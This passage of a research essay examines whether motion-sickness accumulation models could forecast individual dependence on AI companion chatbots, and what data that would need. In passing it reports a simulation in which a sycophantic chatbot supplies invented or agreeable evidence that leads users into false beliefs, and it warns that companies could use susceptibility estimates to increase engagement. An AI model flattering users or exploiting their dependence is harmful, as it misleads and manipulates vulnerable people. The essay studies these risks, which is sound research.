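| Recovery | Ratings fall within minutes of stopping | Some evidence from a two-week break |
| Re-exposure | Sickness returns faster | Almost no evidence |
| Output | Symptom rating from 0 to 10 | Several questionnaires that can disagree |

Hours of chatbot use are probably a poor input for an accumulation model. In their slalom study, Irmak and colleagues could use the car's sideways acceleration in place of sensory conflict because the fitted gain would correct for any constant difference in scale. Hours of use would work the same way only if every hour delivered a similar dose, and an hour discussing recipes probably doesn't deliver the same dose as an hour discussing a divorce.

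Time may not be the best simple measure. Among the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), those who felt dependent on AI used chatbots more often than the others, but their sessions weren't significantly longer. A model that added up hours would count one long session the same as many short ones with the same total length.

The conflict stage has no tested equivalent in companion use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes the closest candidate, which is users' distress when a companion replied in a way they didn't expect. One user told her companion, "It feels like you're no longer as invested in our relationship."

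But disappointment can explain distress more easily than it can explain dependence. Shi and colleagues argue that people come to rely on AI for support partly because its replies are better than they expected. Oman's model can leave out the sign of the conflict, but a companion model would have to include it, since a pleasant surprise and a disappointment probably affect the user differently.

The lack of a conflict stage also creates a practical problem for a companion's designers. The controller in *Reducing Discomfort in Driving Simulators* minimises conflict at each moment because the accumulated sickness score responds too slowly to guide it. Researchers have not tied any such early signal in companion use to later dependence, so designers might have to wait weeks to learn whether a change had helped.

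### A stimulus that adapts

An AI companion adapts to its user. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes how a user's belief can shape the chatbot's replies, which then strengthen the belief. A simulation produced this pattern, but the same language model played both the user and the chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about people.

Some companions have accumulation built in. *ZifaMem* (2026) describes software that gives the companion a mood of its own. The user's messages push the mood up or down, and it gradually returns to a level that depends on the companion's personality. The same message can therefore get a different reply an hour later. To forecast the user's state, a model might have to track the companion's state too.

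Companies also change the stimulus for all their users at once. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, it initially removed the older GPT-4o from the standard menu. One user wrote that an update "felt like an unwanted breakup", according to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companions. Another said that recreating a character on a different service wouldn't bring back the same companion.

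An update to the companion could change a user's gain overnight, which might make parameters fitted earlier useless. Researchers outside the company may not know about the change. The year-long Character.AI study, *Living with AI Companions*, lacked the platform's records of model updates or moderation rules, so it couldn't determine whether either had affected its results.

### Carry-over, breaks and returns

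In the Character.AI study, someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average at the start was still about 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. Stable habits, stable circumstances or feedback could explain this without carry-over in the model's sense. Even for B, only 0.02% of today's state would remain after 52 weeks.

Life events also change users' states. If a breakup added 1 to both users' states, about 0.1 would remain in A's after four weeks and 0.5 in B's. A model that left out the breakup would count that distress, or the recovery from it, as an effect of the chatbot.

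How often this happens is unclear. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the companion users Yuan and colleagues interviewed often said they had turned to the chatbot during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. But Folk and Dunn found no general increase in chatbot use after major life events. Both findings could be right if only a small share of people turn to an AI companion after a breakup, since interviews with companion users would mainly reach those people.

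The clearest evidence on breaks comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose participants gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Over the two weeks, the number of people the two-week group reported seeing each day rose relative to the one-day group's. This looks like accumulation, since the difference in AI use stayed roughly constant while its apparent effect grew.

The results after the break fit the illustrative model less well. Two weeks later, the two-week group felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, although neither difference had been significant when the break ended. In the model, the gap between the groups would be largest at the end of the break and shrink once their use was the same again. A chain of states could produce a delay, for example if the break first changed people's social habits and those habits then changed how they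 felt. Another possibility is that the groups' use stayed different after the break. The two-week group said they were still using AI less, but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference.

In hypersensitivity, sickness returns faster on re-exposure. The equivalent in companion use would be a former user who becomes dependent again within days. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) counts relapse among the six standard components of behavioural addiction. To establish hypersensitivity, a researcher would also have to show that dependence rises faster the second time under the same use.

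Previous experience seems to affect how people respond to a new chatbot. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 companion users to chat with an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their views of it had begun to converge on their views of their own companions. The study included no newcomers to companions, so it can't show whether they would have taken longer.

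### What the output should be

Dependence on a chatbot is harder to notice than motion sickness while the chatbot is available. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) reports that dependence becomes most visible during disruptions, when some users described losing their shared history with the AI as "profound grief". A dependence score could therefore jump on the day of an outage even if the dependence had been building for months.

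Questionnaires don't fully solve this. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, existing scales of AI dependence didn't match participants' own accounts of whether they were dependent. Two forecasters could use the same chat records and model but rank users differently because they chose different scales.

One score also can't represent benefit and harm that occur together. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried to separate lasting differences between students from changes within each student using a stricter model, but couldn't get it to work. The two pathways may therefore partly reflect what kinds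 of students seek support from AI.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found a similar split in Guangzhou, China. People who used AI for companionship were less lonely than people who didn't, but among the users, the more dependent ones were lonelier. The study surveyed people only once, so loneliness may have caused the dependence. Still, a model with one state for "companion effects" would have to average the two results.

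A better design would model dependence, distress and perhaps time with other people as separate states, each with its own gain and carried-over share. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support for this. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew by about 40% between the first week and the fourth. The gap between the two groups in comfort with sharing personal information more than doubled over the same period. The illustrative model would need a carried-over share of about 0.3 for reliance and 0.6 for comfort with sharing to match both patterns.

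### Rival models

In the illustrative model, the state can rise towards a level during steady use and fade during a break. Other plausible models predict different patterns, and the clearest way to compare them is to follow the same people through steady use, a break and a return to use.

| Model | During steady use | During a break | After use resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple accumulation | State rises and levels off | State fades towards its starting level | State climbs again at the old rate |
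| Habituation | Reaction weakens | Sensitivity recovers | Reaction is strong again for a while |
| Liking and wanting | Wanting rises as liking falls | The two change at different speeds | Use is frequent but brings little pleasure |
| Opponent process | Mood benefit shrinks | Mood drops below its level before any use | Relief is immediate |
| Sudden threshold | State is stable, then jumps | State may stay high | Same use can lead to either level |

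**Habituation** is a weaker reaction to a stimulus after repeated exposure. If A's gain fell by 10% a week, A's state would peak at about 1.5 in the third week and drop to 0.7 by the twelfth, even if A's use stayed the same. Motion sickness researchers space out their sessions to avoid this effect. In *Amplitude and Temporal Dynamics of Motion Sickness*, the sessions were an average of 30.6 days apart.

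Some companion data fit habituation. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, the appeal of the warm chatbots faded. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. A further test would be to give people a new character. If their enthusiasm returned, they had tired of one chatbot rather than of companionship.

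A model may need separate states for **liking and wanting**. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, separation distress rose as the appeal of the warm chatbots fell. Habituation alone can't explain this, but a model with two states can if liking habituates while wanting accumulates. Of the rival models, this one has the most human data supporting it, although the trial measured wanting only four times per person.

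A single state could still produce the same pattern if it both raised wanting and lowered liking. Breaks from chatting would help distinguish one state from two, because with one state both ratings should return to normal at the same speed. Researchers would also need to let people choose how much to chat, to test whether wanting drives use. Kirk and colleagues found that participants with more separation distress had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship, but their trial set the chat schedule, so it couldn't test this.

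Opponent-process theory, which the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in the 1970s, holds that a pleasant reaction sets off a slower, unpleasant one that grows with repetition. Suppose each week of companion use lifts a user's mood by 1 but also adds 0.12 to an opposing state, 85% of which carries over to the next week. As she keeps using the companion, the net benefit shrinks from almost 1 to 0.2. If she then stops, the lift disappears at once but the opposing state remains, so her mood falls to 0.8 below its level before she started. Four weeks later, it is still 0.4 below.

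This model would explain both tolerance and withdrawal, which are signs of addiction. A user would need to use the companion more to get the same benefit, and she would feel worse when she stopped. She would also have a reason to return, because use would bring relief even if it no longer brought much pleasure.

A low mood after losing a companion wouldn't confirm the theory, because grief would look the same. Better evidence would be a dip in mood during a short break with a known end date, especially if it were deeper in people who had used the companion for longer. Zhao and colleagues' participants had no significant change in mood during their two weeks without AI. That counts against strong withdrawal in people who use ChatGPT mainly for work, but companion users may react differently.

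**Sudden thresholds** are the hardest case for a forecaster. Suppose A's state gains an extra 1 each week whenever it is above 2.5, perhaps because A has begun to cancel plans with friends. At the usual exposure of 1, A stays at 2. A single week at 1.4 raises the state to 2.4, after which it drifts back to 2. A single week at 2 raises it to 3, and it keeps climbing to 4 even after use returns to normal. Halving use would then lower the state only to 3, which is still above the threshold. The state would fall below 2.5 only if use dropped to less than a quarter of its usual level.

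One sign of such a threshold would be that users with the same current habits cluster at two distinct levels, with few in between. Another would be a jump after one unusual week, particularly if it didn't reverse afterward. Feedback between state and use can also cause escalation, but in that case use has to keep rising along with the state.

The level a person reaches can depend on chance. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated perfectly rational users who were undecided between a true belief and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, the user stated an opinion and the chatbot replied with a piece of evidence, sometimes invented or selected to agree with her. Each reply changed her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she became 99% sure of the false belief once 12 more replies had supported it than opposed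 it.

All the simulated users started out identical. When the chatbot flattered them often, some soon became confident of the truth and others of the falsehood, depending on which opinion they happened to voice early on and which evidence came up. When it flattered them in every reply, half ended up deluded. These simulations modeled belief and did not measure dependence. But if dependence has a similar tipping point, even a forecaster who knew a user's gain and carried-over share exactly could give only the odds of each outcome.

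## What data would be needed, and what is missing

Once User A and User B, the quick and slow reactors in the illustrative model, have both settled at 2, a researcher can't tell them apart by watching them chat for the same time every week. From their records, the researcher can calculate only k/(1 − a), and countless pairs of gain (k) and carried-over share (a) give the same value, including 1 and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.85, and 0.1 and 0.95.

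A parameter is identifiable if different values would produce different data. In this model, gain and carry-over are identifiable only if exposure starts, stops or varies. If both users stop for a week, A's state falls to 1 and B's falls only to 1.7. The share that remains is the carry-over, a, which can then be used with the settled level to calculate the gain, k.

The change in exposure should also come from outside the user, so that her state doesn't determine how much she chats.

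### Noisy ratings and short records

Suppose one unit of the model's state equals 20 points on a 100-point questionnaire, so A and B both settle at 40. Suppose also that each rating is typically off by 10 points for temporary reasons. The table gives the standard error of the fitted carried-over share, which is how far off that estimate typically is.

| Schedule | User A (true share 0.5) | User B (true share 0.85) |
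|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of steady use after settling, rated weekly | No estimate possible | No estimate possible |
| First four weeks of use, rated weekly | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| First eight weeks of use, rated weekly | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| First four weeks of use, then four weeks off, rated weekly | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| The same with a break, rated daily | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The share must lie between 0 and 1, so with an error of 0.82, we can learn almost nothing from four weekly ratings about how slowly B recovers. Replacing the second month of use with a break cuts the error by about a third with no extra ratings.

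These are best cases. They assume that the model is right, that the state was 0 before the first chat, and that the errors in different ratings are unrelated. The last assumption is doubtful for daily ratings, because a bad mood can last for days.

In the motion sickness experiments, people gave a rating every 30 or 40 seconds, so half an hour of motion produced 45 to 60 ratings. Even with that many ratings, Kotian and colleagues could reliably fit only two parameters per person. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress four times and kept each person's chatbot at the same warmth all month. Their schedule included a two-day break every weekend, but participants rated their attachment only on Fridays, so we can't tell whether it faded by Monday.

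The length of the record matters as much as the number of ratings. Half an hour of motion is about three and a half times the median slow time constant in *Amplitude and Temporal Dynamics of Motion Sickness*. B's time constant is about six weeks, so an equivalent record would have to run for 22 weeks.

### What to record

Hours alone are a poor measure of exposure. A useful log would also include each session's start and end times, its topic, how warm the replies were, and the model version. Fabes and colleagues also list whether use is steady or comes in bursts, and whether anything happened that damaged the relationship. The log should cover every chatbot the person uses, since someone who takes a break from Replika may turn to ChatGPT.

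Participants would also need to report life events, such as breakups, with their dates.

The Misery Scale works well for frequent ratings because its levels correspond to signs that people recognise, such as nausea or retching. A daily scale for dependence could do the same. This one is hypothetical:

| Rating | What happened today |
|---|---|
| 0 | No urge to chat outside planned times |
| 1 | An urge that passed |
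| 2 | Chatted much longer than intended |
| 3 | Lost sleep, or put off work or seeing someone, to keep chatting |
| 4 | Tried to stop and couldn't |

Researchers would have to check whether the signs usually appear in this order, since some users may lose sleep for months without trying to stop. They would also need to rate distress and benefit separately, for example by recording whether a user still felt calmer an hour after a chat or called a friend because of it.

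People can rate their emotions several times a day for at least a short time. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), participants did so before and after guided conversations with a companion, in the morning, in the evening and whenever they wanted to log something. Nineteen of the 24 participants completed the two weeks. The system also estimated their emotions at the same moments, so researchers can use this kind of study to check whether software could replace some of the questions.

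Motion sickness research gives a reason for caution about replacing people's own ratings with physical measurements. Irmak and colleagues measured participants' skin conductance, which changes with sweating. It was related to sickness across the group, but it varied so much that they considered it unlikely to replace ratings.

### Current dependence scales

The many existing scales for dependence on AI measure different things. The eight-item scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* covers excessive trust, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without a chatbot. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 items about loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, changes in mood and negative effects on life.

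Other researchers adapt scales about relationships between people. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* uses questions about craving a partner, with the partner replaced by AI. The studies reviewed in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* explain emotional dependence using ideas as different as a theory of love and a model of behavioural addiction.

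A harm rate requires a cutoff, but the eight-item scale has no clinical one, and choosing one is difficult. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, young adults who called themselves dependent typically gave 2.5 out of 5 to the statement that they always needed chatbots to be available, while others typically gave 1. The item separates the two groups, but a cutoff at "agree" would miss most of those who called themselves dependent.

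Much of the evidence for these scales concerns how well their items agree with one another on a single day. A common measure of this is Cronbach's α, which was 0.948 for the five-item scale in *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents*, close to the maximum of 1. But a high α doesn't show that someone would get a similar score next week, or that their score would fall if they stopped using the chatbot. A scale for an accumulation model needs both properties, which researchers could test by giving it to the same people twice within a few days of steady use and again after a break.

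The survey questions also have to make sense to someone taking a break from the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which someone who hasn't chatted all week can't sensibly answer. She could instead say how much she missed the chatbot today, whether or not she had used it.

### Signs of reliance in conversations

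Researchers can also look for dependence in the chats themselves. *From Reliance to Overreliance* defines 14 behaviours that may indicate reliance, such as looking to the AI for comfort or letting it settle emotional questions, and separates them from 35 kinds of harm. Human coders found at least one of these behaviours in 63.2% of 114 conversation histories from Character.AI and Replika. They found harm linked to the AI in 10.5%, so counting all reliance as harm would have made the harm rate about six times as high.

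Language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours well enough to meet the researchers' standard. The researchers built test sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour being tested, but real messages show it much less often. For example, people sought emotional support from the AI in about 1.4% of their messages. The best detector for this behaviour scored 0.78 on F1, a measure that combines the share of cases caught with the share of flags that are correct.

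If both shares were 78% in the test sets, the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the other messages. At the real frequency, about 17% of its flags would then be correct. The actual figure could be higher, because half of the other messages in the test sets showed different signs of reliance and were probably harder than usual to classify.

No model detected compulsive returns to the chatbot or statements that a user no longer needed to talk to other people. Both are central to people's fears about dependence, but the coders found only one example of the first and five of the second. Time stamps would probably show compulsive use better than text does, and a diary would better show contact with other people.

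Most of the histories were also too short to show how one person changes. Among the 63 participants with usable time stamps, the median history covered 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours. Five people's histories contained 61% of the messages that showed reliance.

### Breaks, repeated trials and shared information

A randomised break is the simplest way to change exposure. Zhao and colleagues enforced theirs by blocking 36 addresses of AI services and checking participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Of the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% had kept to the break. But each person had only one break, so the trial is much better for estimating an average effect than one person's parameters. The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that someone deeply attached to a companion might refuse.

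A better schedule for studying individuals would repeat the cycle of exposure, a break and renewed exposure. *Relating individual motion sickness levels to subjective discomfort ratings* reports that each person in the Delft simulator experiment went through four such cycles, with up to 60 minutes of motion before the break and up to 30 after it. For companions, one cycle could be four weeks of usual use, two weeks off and four more weeks of use, with a random start date for the break. Two cycles would take 20 weeks.

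This would be a form of **single-person trial**, in which researchers switch one participant between conditions several times and compare the results. Doctors usually leave a gap between treatments so the first can wear off. B's state would take about 14 weeks to fall by 90%, so researchers studying AI companions would have to model the carry-over from one condition to the next instead of waiting for it to disappear.

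A **micro-randomised trial** makes many small random changes. For instance, each time a user opened the app, researchers could randomise whether it suggests a pause after 20 minutes. Data from hundreds of these sessions could show how the suggestion affects her mood or use over the next few hours, but much less about a state that builds up over months, because each change is so brief.

**Hierarchical models** make better use of short records by combining a person's data with information about the group. In the simplest version:

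Combined estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average

w = V / (V + E²)

V is the variance of the true values across people, and E is the standard error of the person's own estimate. Suppose carried-over shares average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and one user's own data give an estimate of 0.9. If her standard error is 0.15, the weight on her own estimate, w, is 0.5 and the combined estimate is 0.80. If her standard error is 0.35, w is about 0.16 and the combined estimate is 0.73.

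This reduces the average error, but it pulls estimates for unusual people towards the middle, including those for the highly susceptible users whom a warning system most needs to find. The problem is worse if a few people are extreme. Kotian and colleagues (2023) fitted motion sickness gains with a median of 2 and a standard deviation of 3.8, so some people's gains must have been several times the median. A model of companion harm should allow for similar extremes, or for separate clusters of users.

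### The decisive test

To test personal forecasting, researchers would fit each user's parameters to data from one period, set the forecasts for a second period in advance, and compare them with the user's ratings from that period. These personal forecasts would have to be more accurate than three simpler ones.

| Simpler forecast | What it would mean to beat it |
|---|---|
| Group average, from one set of parameters for everyone | Users differ enough for personal data to help |
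| The user's last rating | The model is more useful than a regular check-in |
| Another user's parameters | The parameters contain information about this particular user |

The second period must include a change in use. While A and B stay settled at 2, the last rating is as accurate a forecast as the noise allows. Within a week of the start of a break, that rating is too high by 1 for A and by 0.3 for B, and a model with the right parameters can forecast more accurately.

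Forecasters should also use planned exposure rather than later usage logs. If a user chats more as she gets worse, those logs already partly reflect the harm being predicted.

The test would need more people than the motion sickness experiments had. Suppose personal forecasts are more accurate than the group forecast by an average of 2 points out of 100, but this advantage varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. The study would need about 200 users to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If a fifth dropped out, about 250 would need to enroll.

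The average error could be low even if forecasts fail for some users, because most users may change very little and be easy to predict. Researchers should therefore report errors separately for users who got much worse. They should also test forecasts of benefit, such as which users will become less lonely, against the same three alternatives.

### What is missing

The closest study to this design is *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026). It asked 102 experienced companion users to chat with characters on a research platform for a week, then stop for a week. Participants rated their mood three times a day during the first week and filled in a depression questionnaire at the start and after each week.

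Mood tended to improve within a day's chats. In a group of ten people with mild distress, depression scores fell during the week of use and rose again in the week off. The chats may have had a benefit that then wore off, but the evidence is weak. The study had no comparison group, and Deng and colleagues formed their groups partly from the first depression scores, so people who started with high scores would tend to score lower the next time even if the chats had no effect.

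The paper also reports a p-value of 0.040 for the later rise, but its reported Z score of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29. Participants rated their mood only when they chatted, so the questionnaire at the end of the week off is the only measurement of recovery.

Other studies have either frequent ratings or a long follow-up, but not both.

| Study | Length | Ratings per person | Planned break |
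|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 2 weeks | 21 of mood, 3 of depression | 1 week |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | About 20 of liking, 4 of separation distress | Weekends only |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5 weeks | 6 of loneliness, plus daily diaries | 1 or 14 days |
| Folk and Dunn | 1 year | 4 surveys | None |
| *Living with AI Companions* | About 1 year | 2 surveys | None |

The studies that follow users the longest also lose many of the intensive users, whose data matter most here. In *Living with AI Companions*, each additional standard deviation in intensity of chatbot use was associated with about 37% lower odds of returning for the second survey. About 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment platform, so the researchers couldn't contact them.

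**Committed companion users** have mostly been studied through interviews and surveys. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) interviewed young adults in current or past relationships with an AI, some of whom also kept a diary for a week. Participants chose which parts of their old chats to share, so the excerpts can't serve as a complete record of their exposure. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) recruited from Reddit communities, whose members are probably more invested in their companions than most users. It recommends diary studies that follow people as they move from intensive to moderate use or stop.

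Researchers can't easily create a sample of long-term users by recruiting newcomers. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 65 people who had been assigned to Replika answered a follow-up. Fourteen had kept using it after the trial, and only six were still using it. At that rate, a study would need about 1,100 newcomers to have 100 still using the app a month after the study ended.

**Recovery after stopping** is also poorly documented. The two surveys in *Living with AI Companions* were a year apart, so they can't show how people felt in the weeks after they stopped. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* draws on 79 Reddit entries about attempts to recover. Building human relationships helped all four people who had used chatbots as companions and none of the three who had used them for escapist role-play. These numbers are tiny, and people who stopped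 without difficulty had less reason to post.

**Minors** appear in surveys and online posts but not in studies that could reveal their individual parameters. The five-item dependence scale, for example, came from a survey of 1,622 adolescents. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who used Character.AI more and more, tried to quit and relapsed. One reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Such posts suggest patterns to test, but don't show how common the patterns are or whether dependence returns faster the second time.

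California's default limits on children's chatbot use, due in July 2027, will change many children's exposure without researchers having to intervene. Researchers could learn how these children respond by collecting ratings before and after the limits begin, and comparing them with ratings from children in states without limits.

**People with mental illness** are also missing. Deng and colleagues excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition or in psychiatric treatment, though 23 of their 102 participants still had high scores for depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Mehta and colleagues studied people with delusions, but only after the harm had happened.

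The most important gap may be evidence of **repeatability**. Irmak, de Winkel and colleagues tested each person only once at each frequency of motion, with sessions at least four days apart. They justified this by citing earlier evidence that people's motion sickness is similar from one session to the next. Companion researchers can't yet cite similar evidence, because no published companion study appears to have put the same users through the same period of use and break twice.

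### Ethics and access to data

Motion sickness researchers can make volunteers feel ill because the nausea usually passes quickly and the experimenter can stop when it reaches an agreed rating. Dependence on an AI companion might last for months, and stopping the chats might make a person feel worse at first. Researchers must not make people dependent to measure their susceptibility, but they can study people who have already chosen to use companions and ask some of them to reduce or pause their use.

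Breaks can also cause harm. A user may lose her main source of comfort, so she should be free to end the break at any time and have human support available. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, and participants used it only for technical problems. That is reassuring about short daily chats among adults in the general population, but it is little evidence about the effects of taking a companion away from someone who depends on it.

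Excluding everyone at risk would make a study safer but leave its forecasts untested on the people most likely to need them. Researchers could start with logs of ordinary use, then ask healthy adults to take short breaks from their AI companions, and include people with mental illness only if the earlier results were reassuring and clinicians were closely involved.

Companies hold the most complete records of what users were exposed to, including changes to the chatbot that users never see. Hwang and colleagues say that limited access to such data is one reason there are so few studies of companion users. Asking users to donate their records is a partial solution. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, 167 of 303 survey respondents agreed to share their chats, and 37 of those provided only screenshots. In Zhao and colleagues' follow-up, 326 of 442 people shared records of when and how much they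 had used ChatGPT. The groups aren't directly comparable, but people may be more willing to share usage times than private messages.

Many studies wouldn't need the messages. Software on a user's phone could label each conversation's topic and tone, then send researchers only the labels, times and model version. This would also protect the partners, friends and relatives whom users discuss, and who never agreed to take part. For research that does need the text, *From Reliance to Overreliance* used openly available models, run on the researchers' own computers, to avoid sending intimate chats to another company.

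Estimates of susceptibility would be sensitive too. A company could use a high gain to decide which users to warn, or to find those it could most easily keep chatting. *From Reliance to Overreliance* cautions that companies could store signs of reliance as permanent profiles or use them to increase engagement. One safeguard would be to calculate the parameters on the user's phone and let her decide who sees them.
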